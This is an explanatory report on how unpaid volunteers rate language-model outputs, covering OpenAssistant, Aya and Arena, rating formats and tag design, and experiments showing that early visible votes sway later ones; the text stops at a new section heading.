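# Volunteer Ratings of Language-Model Outputs: Reliability, Votes, Tags, Badges and Comparison with Experts

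## Who the volunteers are and what their ratings are used for

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. A rater reads the prompt and the model's answer, then records a score from one to five, a choice of the better of two answers, or a yes-or-no tag such as "hate speech". Companies that build models generally pay people for this work, but since 2023 a few large projects have gathered ratings from unpaid members of the public. Developers use the ratings to train reward models, filter datasets and rank models.

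### What happens to a rating

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train assistants such as ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which OpenAI researchers published in 2022 for their model InstructGPT. First, people write example answers to prompts, and developers train a language model to imitate those answers. People then rank several of that model's answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

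Suppose a rater prefers one of two answers. The reward model scores the preferred answer r_w and the other r_l, and training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Minimising the loss therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. A rater who ranks four answers supplies six such pairs. When the rater is wrong, training moves the scores the wrong way, and the reward model can repeat the mistake on answers that no person ever reads.

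A simpler use of the ratings is to filter data. OpenAssistant's software removed messages that several volunteers had flagged as spam, and the project trained one version of Falcon-40B, an openly available language model, only on the top-ranked conversation threads. Wrong judgments let bad messages into the dataset or remove good ones.

A ranking of models uses many votes per model, so it can remain reliable even if a fair number of them are careless. Random votes shrink the measured gaps between models but tend to leave their order unchanged. A preference that most voters share, such as one for long answers, changes the order, and collecting more votes does not correct this.

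### Volunteers, crowdworkers and experts

A volunteer rater judges model outputs without pay and usually without training. A crowdworker is paid per task or per hour to do the same, usually through an online platform. An expert rater, such as a physician who checks medical answers, is chosen for relevant knowledge or training. Volunteers can also have skills that a task requires. Aya, a volunteer project for many languages, asked contributors at sign-up which languages they were proficient in, though it relied on their own reports.

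Some volunteers hardly think of themselves as volunteers. They visit a website to use a chatbot for free and, while using it, click on the better of two answers. They are untrained and judge answers to their own questions, so they have a stake in the answers but share no common standard with other voters.

Paid raters and volunteers differ in how much each person contributes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares its votes with other preference datasets, including Anthropic's HH, for which the company used paid crowdworkers. HH had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or about 2,400 per person. Chatbot Arena had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, fewer than three per person. An organiser can instruct 143 people and check each one's work, but can learn very little from three votes about whether the person who cast them was careful.

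### OpenAssistant, Aya and Chatbot Arena

OpenAssistant aimed to give researchers open access to the kind of data that companies kept private. Over 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, labelled messages and ranked competing replies. The dataset, which Kilcher and colleagues released in 2023, contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, an average of about 34 per volunteer. Writing prompts was so popular that 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contain only an opening prompt.

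Other people wrote most of the messages these volunteers rated. About 5% of the messages (8,576) were openly synthetic. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some contributors pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and deleted their messages, but they acknowledge that their filters could not find every case.

OpenAssistant's evidence therefore applies only partly to model outputs. Its experience with spam, moderation and uneven effort should be relevant to any volunteer project, but its evidence on how well volunteers judge answers is less useful. Human replies differ in effort, spelling and tone, which makes some comparisons easy, whereas two answers from strong models may both read well and differ in one factual detail.

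OpenAssistant trained its reward model on rankings of human replies, whereas InstructGPT used rankings of a model's answers. On the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the RLHF version scored higher than the version without RLHF on a set of language-understanding tasks (68.51 against 68.03) and in a ranking with language models as judges (1,068 against 979), but lower on HumanEval, a test of programming (0.15 against 0.20). Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the human-written replies are at least part of the reason RLHF did not help more. They had not yet tested this by collecting rankings of their own models' answers.

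Aya's organisers, led by Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wanted training examples in languages that most datasets neglect. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries, whose work produced 204,114 prompts with answers in 65 languages. Contributors wrote new examples, edited existing ones and gave feedback on the quality of others' submissions. Rating was one part of building and checking the dataset, so Aya is less useful for studying how volunteers choose between two model answers.

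Chatbot Arena collects that choice. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues announced it in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) after its first week, when it had about 4,700 votes and a leaderboard of nine models. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025 as LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026. Its owner, Arena Intelligence Inc., is a private company with venture-capital investors. The company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

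Arena's own figures for June 2026 are more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also offers a plain chat mode without voting. The voters are unpaid, but Arena sells evaluations based on their votes. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations. The customers include some of the AI laboratories whose models Arena ranks. OpenAssistant and Aya, by contrast, released their data under permissive licences.

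To vote on Arena, a user types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. In the version that Chiang and colleagues described, the user could pick a winner, press "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation until one model did better. The names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard counts only votes cast before the names appear and excludes those from a separate mode where users choose which models to compare. People may vote as often as they like.

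Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy for its leaderboard, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears there. Developers may also enter several variants of unreleased models under code names and receive the results privately. At least one model in every pair must be publicly available, and at least 20% of the pairs must consist of public models only. Arena gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models so that they can improve the models. Votes can therefore influence training as well as rankings, and LMArena used to tell its voters that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained".

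### Who takes part, and why

The best-known figures on OpenAssistant's volunteers come from a survey that the organisers announced on Discord, the chat service where the project's community met. Of the 270 respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues apply these figures to the annotators as a whole, but the respondents make up only about 2% of the volunteers. They also note that recruiting through Discord favoured people who were active there at the time, so the figures describe those volunteers better than less active ones.

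Aya's demographic figures are more reliable because its registration form asked for them. About 68.1% of registered users identified as male and 28.5% as female, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. India had the most registered users, with 346, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. Registration figures don't show who did the work. Asia accounted for 58.8% of contributions and Africa for 27.4%, although only 14 of the project's original 101 target languages were African. The remaining 13.8% came from Europe, Latin America and all other regions combined, although 42 of the target languages were European.

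OpenAssistant had a similar imbalance between individuals. Kilcher and colleagues found that a few "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and they warn that these users' values and interests probably weigh too heavily in it. The total number of ratings doesn't reveal such an imbalance. If ten enthusiasts give 900 ratings each and a thousand other people give one each, the project can truthfully announce 10,000 ratings from 1,010 volunteers, even though ten people gave 90% of them. Anyone judging such a dataset should ask for the number of ratings per person before looking at the total.

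Evidence on why people volunteer is thin. OpenAssistant surveyed its contributors about their motives, and Kilcher and colleagues chart the answers by education level. In the text, they say that motives varied widely but do not discuss individual ones. About 62% of respondents found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, 41% found them repetitive, and over 95% were glad to have contributed. About 40% had never worked on a community project before. Many users said they most enjoyed writing replies as the assistant, the most laborious task, because of the range of topics. People who had lost interest were less likely to see the survey, so the results probably overstate how satisfied volunteers were.

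For Aya, Singh and colleagues suggest that participation differed between regions because of the time it required, cultural beliefs about sharing data, or a sense that existing technology served people's languages badly. They did not test these explanations and call for further research. Arena relies less on its users' idealism. Chiang and colleagues encouraged people to take part by offering free access to over 50 models, and the chance to ask their own questions was another incentive. These users come mainly for answers and vote as a by-product, which helps explain how Arena grew far larger than OpenAssistant or Aya.

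### Agreement and correctness

Calling volunteer ratings reliable can mean that the raters agree with each other or that their ratings are correct. Researchers can measure agreement from the ratings alone, as a simple percentage or with coefficients that account for chance agreement. To measure correctness, they must compare the ratings with an outside reference, such as established answers or the judgment of a suitable expert.

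Volunteers can agree more often without being more accurate. If two volunteers each mark answers as true or false with 80% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the answers, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they share a misconception and are wrong on exactly the same answers, they agree on 100%, but each is still 80% accurate.

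Low agreement limits how accurate two raters can be on average. When they disagree about a true-or-false question, one of them is wrong. With 68% agreement, they disagree on 32% of the items, so at least 16% of their judgments are wrong and their average accuracy is at most 84%. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because both raters can give the same wrong answer.

Some prompts have no correct answer. Two readers may prefer different poems for good reasons, and Kilcher and colleagues collected several independent rankings of each set of replies because preferences vary so much. Still, OpenAssistant told volunteers in its guidelines to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, to look facts up, and to skip a message if they could not tell whether it was valid, so those ratings can be wrong. Arena gives its voters no common rubric and asks only which answer they prefer. A vote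 for a charming but false answer accurately records that person's preference, and it becomes an error only when someone reads the leaderboard as a ranking of which model is most often right.

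## Writing the rating task: scales, comparisons and tags

To learn more than which answer people prefer, such as whether either answer is true, an organiser has to add questions, and each one takes volunteers time. Organisers usually ask volunteers to score one answer on a scale, rank several answers, pick the better of two, or tag particular faults.

### What each format measures

A score records how good an answer is on its own. If a volunteer gives two answers a 4 and a 5, the organiser learns that both are good as well as which is better. But people use the same scale differently. When annotators scored paintings for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each annotator's scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. If the harshest of these annotators rated one answer and the most lenient rated another of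 equal quality, the second would score more than a point higher.

A ranking avoids this problem because the same person judges every answer in it. It also takes less reading. A volunteer who ranks five answers reads each of them once, whereas comparing the ten pairs separately would take twenty readings. But the volunteer has to keep five answers in mind, and the order doesn't show how far apart the answers are or whether any of them is good.

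A pairwise vote takes less effort, which suits people who came to a website mainly to use a chatbot. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site where unpaid members of the public compare two unnamed models without creating an account. The site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. Users who are willing to give more detail can also react to single messages.

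A vote, like a ranking, doesn't show whether the winner is any good. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), whose own tests use language models as judges, lists other weaknesses of comparisons. An answer's length or position on the screen is more likely to sway the judge than when answers are scored separately, and choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

A "tie" vote can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the rater didn't want to decide. Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell" let volunteers say which they mean. Analysts often discard ties, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, leaves them out. In the study of paintings, some annotators never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

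Tags record particular faults, such as an answer in the wrong language. A single tag takes little time to apply once a rater has read the answer, but each additional tag requires another decision. How consistently raters use a tag depends heavily on its definition.

### Experiments with scores and comparisons

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, paid professional translators to judge English-to-Japanese translations by nine machine systems and one human. The translators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100, seeing one to four translations of the same text at a time. Two sets of translators did the work, and some translations appeared twice, so the researchers could check how closely translators' scores matched each other's and their own earlier scores.

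| Translations on screen | Seconds per paragraph | Gap between two people's scores | Gap between one person's repeated scores | Errors marked per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

The gaps are average differences in points. With three translations on the screen, the work took 31% less time than with one, and different people's scores were three points closer together. This is the only comparison of the gaps between people in which the 99% confidence intervals don't overlap. Each translator's own scores did not clearly become more consistent. The translators also marked fewer errors, so they may have saved part of the time by checking less thoroughly. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once.

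Chatbot answers are probably harder to compare in this way, because two answers to an open question can take entirely different approaches, while translations of one text tend to contain errors in the same places.

The experiment compared scores given one at a time with scores given side by side. Studies comparing scores with plain choices have had mixed results. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), trained annotators took 45.2 seconds per example to make a binary choice and 52.8 seconds to use a five-point scale. Agreement was slightly higher with the scale, but each group had only five people, and the paper promotes a method of its own, which it reports as better than both. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions. They were not significantly faster at comparing than at scoring, but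 they found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous.

Combining scores with a choice can work better than using either alone. Evaluators for *SAM Audio* (2025) scored two audio outputs side by side and then said which they preferred. They agreed with each other more than evaluators who only scored or only chose. Each item took about two minutes, compared with one minute for a choice alone. Judging outputs side by side reduced the uncertainty about the difference between models by up to 20% compared with rating them singly. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so achieving a 20% reduction with single ratings would take about 56% more of them (1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.56).

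Side-by-side scores depend on which other outputs are shown. *SAM Audio* reports that an output scored lower when it appeared next to a better one. Zouhar and colleagues found the same effect among their translators, but it averaged only half a point out of 100. An organiser can reduce the problem by randomising which answers appear together.

Raters can disagree even when the task is a simple choice. For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this moderate agreement to the task's subjectivity.

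Agreement figures for two formats are comparable only if they use the same measure. *Frankentext* (2025), which had three people judge model-written stories, reports raw agreement of 0.67 to 0.97 for questions about single stories but a chance-corrected figure for comparisons. Raw agreement can look high when one answer is very common. If two people each call 90% of stories coherent at random, without reading them, they will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

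On this evidence, a project that only needs to know which model people prefer should ask volunteers to choose between two answers. A project that needs to discard bad answers also needs scores or tags, because the better of two answers can still be bad. If volunteers give scores, it helps to show them two or three answers to the same prompt together.

### OpenAssistant's labelling page

OpenAssistant used scales, tags and rankings. A volunteer labeled a message by reading it and the conversation before it, then answering a list of questions.

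The first question was whether the message was spam. The guidelines, which Kilcher and colleagues reproduce in full, define spam as unrelated text that "doesn't contribute to the previous prompt in any way". Read literally, this excludes a mocking reply that stays on topic, although the organisers wanted volunteers to report trolling too. The guidelines count a reply as bad if it fails to engage with the request, contains incorrect information or ignores relevant parts of the prompt, so a "yes" could mean either that the reply had one wrong date or that it answered a different question.

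Five yes-or-no tags covered the wrong language, inappropriate messages, personally identifying information, hate speech and sexual content. The guidelines define hate speech as "prejudice towards a group classified as protected" by the law of Germany, the UK, the USA "or your country of residence". Few volunteers would have known all of these laws. Including the country of residence also means that two volunteers in different countries could apply the definition correctly and disagree. For example, a volunteer whose country's law protects people for their political opinions would have a reason to tag an insult to a party's supporters, but a volunteer in a country without such a law would not.

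The tag "Not Appropriate" is defined by the question "In case of a user prompt, is it missing a clear request?", although its name suggests offensive content. A volunteer who read the definition would tag a harmless message such as "bananas", while one who read only the button would look for obscenity. The guidelines don't explain what the tag means for an assistant's reply. Kilcher and colleagues count it among the toxicity labels when they compare volunteers' tags with an automatic toxicity detector. Filtering the dataset by this tag will probably remove a mixture of vague prompts and offensive messages.

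Volunteers also rated messages on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness. The quality and politeness scales overlap. Quality means how well a message follows the guidelines, which require politeness, so a rude reply can lose points on both. The harmlessness scale runs from "Violent" to "Harmless", but its definition covers only violence, so advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine could score as harmless. The humour scale runs from serious to humorous, and neither end is better. The published data has categories called "Violence" and "Rudeness" rather than harmlessness and politeness, so users should check which end of each scale is high.

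On a separate page, volunteers ranked replies to the same message by dragging them into order. Under the guidelines, they were not supposed to rank by length, and an "I don't know" reply belonged below the correct replies but above the false ones. Volunteers could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect.

That option adds information that the ranking lacks. Without it, the best of three false replies looks like any other winner, and a reward model trained on the ranking learns to score it above the others. But the option works only when every reply is false. If one of the three is correct, the ranking doesn't show that the other two are wrong, whereas a separate accuracy tag for each reply would.

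### When tags help and when they fail

Tags separate reasons that a single score mixes together. A polite but false reply and a correct but rude one might each get 2 out of 5. Someone building a set of factual examples wants to remove the false reply and perhaps edit the rude one, but can't tell them apart by score, so volunteers need to record what was wrong.

Tags can also help moderators choose which messages to review. OpenAssistant sent messages with guideline tags, such as hate speech, to human moderators. Reviewing these messages is safer than deleting them immediately because, when a fault is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if volunteers make few mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain hate speech, and volunteers tag 90% of those and 2% of the rest. Moderators then receive 90 messages that contain hate speech and 198 that don't, so about two-thirds of the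 tags are wrong.

Even professionals apply long lists of similar tags inconsistently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the errors that professional annotators had marked and categorised in the same translations, using F1, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. F1 was 0.51 when the error category was ignored. It was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.19 for awkward wording, 0.07 for text that was inappropriate in context and zero for the wrong level of formality. The last three are easy to confuse. Annotators also agreed more on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33). Because these annotators had to find the faulty words as well as name the fault, agreement should be somewhat higher for tags on whole messages.

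The same paper reports one case of very high agreement. The guidelines for another set of translations told annotators to give zero to any translation in the wrong language. About 60% of the translations meant for Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Annotators' chance-corrected agreement was above 0.90 for Egyptian Arabic, whereas for nearly all other languages it was below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. People who knew the language could easily recognise the fault, and the guidelines fixed the score. Almaghout and colleagues point out that the high agreement reflects how common this fault was and is not evidence that the annotators were better at judging quality.

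An empty box for an optional tag is ambiguous, because the message may be free of that fault or the volunteer may not have looked for it. OpenAssistant let volunteers attach labels to any message they came across. In the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list, opening prompts and assistant replies always received the full set of questions, but follow-up messages from the person asking received it only 10% of the time. The share of messages with a tag is therefore a poor estimate of how common the fault is. A form with "yes" and "no" buttons for each tag avoids this problem but adds one click per tag.

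### Checklists, written reasons and skip buttons

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes a form for judging a model's advice on hospital patients. The rater first edits a list of criteria while the model's answer is hidden, so that the answer can't influence the edits. The software then reveals the answer, and the rater marks each criterion "accurate" or "not accurate" and writes a short reason. Raters can still go back and change the criteria before they submit, which weakens the safeguard.

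Raters can still disagree about how to apply a checklist. For *ReactionBench* (2026), three people from Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, graded 84 model-written explanations of why someone had reacted to a video. They had a fixed set of criteria and could read explanations by other people for reference, but the average correlation between pairs of raters was only 0.441.

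Written reasons show an organiser what a rater noticed. If a rater marks an answer as false and copies out the false sentence, a moderator can check that sentence, whereas a comment such as "bad" gives the moderator nothing specific to check. But typing takes far longer than clicking, and volunteers can leave whenever they like, so it is sensible to require a reason only for serious judgments, such as a claim that an answer is false, and to accept a few copied words. *CLR-voyance* and *ReactionBench* provide useful designs, but only a trial of the same form with and without written reasons would show whether the reasons make ratings more accurate.

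A skip button can improve accuracy by removing guesses. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers know a subject and judge an answer correctly 95% of the time, while the other 40 guess and are right half the time. Together they are right 77% of the time. If all the guessers skip, the remaining 60 ratings are 95% accurate. The button doesn't help with people who are confident and wrong, and difficult answers may get very few ratings.

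It also helps to record why someone skipped. In another task for *ReactionBench*, annotators explained a reaction in one sentence or chose "not familiar" or "stimulus unclear". A volunteer project can pass an answer that someone skips for lack of knowledge to another person, but should send an unclear one to the organiser.

OpenAssistant's rules on skipping were hard to follow. Volunteers were supposed to rate every criterion unless spam or inappropriate content made this impossible, yet the guidelines also warned them not to "Skip a label just because the reply is spam". The rule about skipping replies they couldn't verify was a further complication. A volunteer could reconcile these instructions, but is unlikely to try in the middle of a task. A single "I can't judge this" button would have been easier to use.

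### Instructions, examples and qualifying tests

Zouhar and colleagues also tested the effect of clearer instructions. In a smaller trial, professional translators used both an older form and a revised one, each showing one translation at a time. The older form had brief descriptions at four points on a scale from 0 to 100. The revised form had steps of five points, fuller descriptions of five score bands and an interactive tutorial. A score of 65 to 80, for example, meant that a translation "needs light proofreading".

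With the revised form, the average gap between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Translators marked more errors (3.5 per paragraph, up from 2.8) but took longer (167 seconds, up from 151). The ranking of systems was about as stable as before when repeated on parts of the data. The researchers changed the instructions, scale and tutorial together, so the trial doesn't show which change mattered most.

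Screen design can affect speed too. In a trial for *Pearmut* (2026), a tool for judging translations, annotators took an average of 145 seconds per item with one interface and 124 with another. The margins of error were 24 and 19 seconds, so the true difference may be much smaller.

An organiser can test the instructions before launch by having five or ten people rate the same 20 answers and discuss the ones they disagree on. The organiser can then rewrite the definitions and use the hardest cases as worked examples. Asking volunteers whether they understood the instructions is a weaker check. About 81% of respondents to OpenAssistant's survey agreed that the website made it clear what to do, but two people can both find "Not Appropriate" clear and use it differently.

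A qualifying test also excludes people who don't apply the instructions as intended. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used one to choose crowdworkers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. For each language, 15 people who described themselves as advanced speakers rated how certain 15 model outputs sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers kept the six raters who best matched their own earlier classifications of the outputs, then chose three of the six by how long they had taken. The Mandarin test also included a handwriting check because many bots had applied.

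The three chosen raters then judged the rest of the outputs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. These values indicate fair to moderate agreement, even after the researchers had turned away four out of five people. There was no unscreened group for comparison, so the figures don't show how much the test helped. The raters disagreed most about whether a statement sounded moderately or strongly certain, a boundary that may be unclear even to careful people. They were also judging the tone of an answer, not its quality.

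Fifteen questions are too few to distinguish good raters from very good ones. If each question has a right answer, someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of getting at least 14 correct, and someone who is right 90% of the time has an 18% chance of getting 12 or fewer. A short test can catch bots and people who haven't read the instructions, but a strict pass mark will also exclude capable volunteers. A test based on the organiser's own judgments also favours people who share the organiser's taste, which is useful for a tag with a fixed definition but harms a project meant to measure public preferences.

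For most volunteer projects, three to five practice answers with immediate explanations are a better start than a strict test. A volunteer who gets one wrong learns the rule and can carry on. The organiser can reserve stricter tests for tasks that require a particular skill, such as fluency in a language.

### A short form for one answer

Suppose someone asks why we have seasons, and a model replies that Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. The reply is fluent and on topic but false, because the tilt of Earth's axis causes the seasons. A volunteer could rate it with this form.

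| Question | Choices | Rating for this reply | Reason for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you judge this reply? | Yes; I don't know the subject; the text is unclear | Yes | Removes guesses and shows whether the reply needs a different volunteer or the organiser's attention |
| Does it address the question? | Yes; partly; no | Yes | Keeps relevance apart from accuracy, which OpenAssistant's definition of a bad reply combined |
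| Is anything in it false? If so, copy the words. | Yes; no; I couldn't check | Yes: "closer to the Sun in summer" | Gives a moderator a specific claim to check without requiring an essay |
| Is it in the wrong language? | Yes; no | No | Makes "no" an explicit answer, so an empty box can't be mistaken for one |
| Does it reveal private details about a real person? | Yes; no | No | Sends a serious but rare problem to a moderator |
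| How good is it overall? | 1: main point wrong or missing; 2: main point partly right; 3: main point right, but other errors; 4: correct, but hard to follow or incomplete; 5: no changes needed | 1 | Gives each score a fixed meaning, so fluent writing can't make up for a false explanation |

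## Using upvotes and downvotes

An upvote or downvote is the quickest rating to give, because a reader clicks an arrow or a thumb beside one message without having to interpret a scale or read a second answer. A website can use these votes to decide which messages to show first, to let authors know how readers received their messages, or to label messages as good or bad for training a model. Different errors matter for each use, so a vote count that works well for one can mislead in another.

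### Sorting, feedback to authors and training

A rough order is enough for sorting, since readers can scroll past a poor answer. But the order affects later counts. Suppose 1,000 people see one answer and 3% of them upvote it, while 200 people see another answer lower on the page and 10% upvote it. A page sorted by total upvotes puts the first answer on top, with 30 votes to 20, which brings it more readers. Sorting by upvotes per view would put the second answer on top.

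Sorting also works badly when votes are scarce. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019) examines how the programming site shows higher-scoring comments and hides the rest. When many comments have no upvotes, their scores can't be used to tell useful comments from useless ones, and the site hides some comments while showing others with the same score. A volunteer project with more answers than voters will have the same problem. It could show unrated answers in random order until each has a few votes.

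An author needs quick feedback that includes a reason. A downvote by itself doesn't give one, so a short menu of reasons after the click would help. If downvotes also take points away from the author, a single hostile reader shouldn't be able to impose that penalty.

Requiring several downvotes works best when people judge the answer separately. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of wrongly downvoting a good answer. Three readers who judge separately will all downvote it 0.1% of the time. If the second and third readers each copy the first vote half the time, all three will downvote it about 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55), or 30 times as often.

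OpenAssistant gave its volunteers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Kilcher and colleagues write that volunteers could lose points for replies that other users had downvoted "by consensus". Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked volunteers by the negative labels, reports and downvotes they had received. They used it to decide whose messages to check, and Kilcher and colleagues say it helped a few moderators keep up with many users. Having a person check is a sensible safeguard, because users might downvote an unpopular joke as well as trolling.

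Votes need the most care when they are used as training labels. People can ignore a poor message at the top of a page, but a reward model learns whatever features are associated with high vote counts, such as a flattering tone. To correct for this later, an organiser has to record how many people saw each message, where it appeared on the page and which earlier votes they could see.

### How one early vote affects later ones

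A comment with many upvotes tends to gain more, but that may be because it is a good comment. To test whether readers follow one another, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site, reported in *Social influence bias* (2013). Ordinary users of the site voted on comments by other people, not on answers from language models.

For five months, the researchers randomly gave each new comment an upvote, a downvote or no vote. UPI (2013) reported that readers viewed the 101,281 comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times. That is about three ratings per comment, so the researchers' vote could make up much of the score the next reader saw.

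According to MIT News, the next person to view a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had a planted upvote than if it had been left untouched. Final ratings of comments with a planted upvote were 25% higher on average. *Meta*, a post about another discussion site's voting system, quotes the paper's finding that readers did not correct for the planted upvote by downvoting these comments more often.

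The average comment on the site scored only 1.9, so a 25% increase adds about half a point. The effect mattered more at the top of the range. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral writes that comments with a planted upvote were 30% more likely to score 10 or more. When a site features its highest-scoring comments, those are the ones most readers see.

A planted downvote had no lasting effect on comments' average score. It made readers more likely to downvote a comment but even more likely to upvote it, apparently because they thought the low score was unfair.

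The extra upvotes could have come from a change in who voted, if a high score attracted people who upvote most things. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that the researchers could examine this because they observed the same users repeatedly. The planted votes increased voting overall, but the researchers found little evidence that these votes attracted a different kind of voter. Some groups of users did give a larger share of upvotes than before, and the researchers concluded that changed opinions were at least part of the effect.

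Planted upvotes led to further upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, asked whether the preference for positive votes was specific to this site. The 25% figure may therefore not apply to other communities, let alone to votes on chatbot answers.

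### Later experiments

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested the same idea on Reddit, a much larger discussion site where unpaid members of the public vote. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software chose 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. It cast each vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

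| Experiment | What people judged | Final score after a planted upvote | Final score after a planted downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments on a news site | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit posts | 11.02% higher | 5.15% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit comments | No significant increase in the average | 37.4% lower |

The results for downvoted comments differ sharply, possibly because the two sites order comments differently. The earlier site ordered them by time alone, so a planted vote changed the number beside a comment but not its position. Reddit orders comments by score and by default shows only the top 200. Glenski and Weninger think one downvote sometimes pushed a comment out of view, which would have kept readers from correcting an unfair vote.

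Visibility affects the results for upvotes too. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the posts' gain to the higher position an upvote gave them. Their experiment therefore measures how an early vote affects a post on a site that sorts by score, while the 2013 experiment comes closer to measuring the influence of the score itself.

The Reddit averages also depend on a few very popular items. More than half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments received no votes at all. Tests that compare whole distributions instead of averages did show a difference for upvoted comments, but it almost disappeared when the planted vote came an hour late. For posts, the delay had little effect.

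Other researchers have looked for the same influence in the ordinary voting records of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where unpaid users vote on each other's answers. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) reports that earlier votes and authors' badges strongly affect how people vote. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) analyses the 120 largest of these sites and proposes a way to adjust for both earlier votes and an answer's position on the page. According to the paper, earlier methods could not correct for both at once.

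Occasional participants may be especially easy to influence. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026), which studies sequential votes on how online communities govern themselves, finds that members on the edge of a community defer to earlier votes more than core members do. OpenAssistant also had a small core of heavy contributors and many people who contributed little, so visible vote counts could have given the first few voters a great deal of influence.

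There is less evidence on AI-generated content. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) adapted Music Lab, an earlier experiment on songs, to AI-generated images. In Music Lab, a song's quality only partly determined its success, because social influence made small early leads grow. The newer study found that different groups of participants developed different tastes. However, people judge an image at a glance, and they may rely on other people's votes more or less when they have to read a long answer.

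*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) found no herding among expert reviewers of machine-learning papers. The organisers of a 2020 conference varied who opened the discussion of each paper, to see whether the first opinion would sway the others. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly depending on who spoke first. Reviewers' scores moved closer together, but the average score hardly changed. The reviewers had all recorded scores before the discussion began, which may have made them less dependent on the first speaker's opinion.

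Simulated voters are a poor substitute for such experiments. *Bias Cascade* (2026) used a language model to simulate 12 readers, who voted in turn on a comment that started at +1, 0 or −1. All 12 upvoted it in every case, producing final scores of 13, 12 and 11. An organiser who relied on this test would wrongly conclude that visible votes don't influence people.

### Collecting judgments before showing anyone else's

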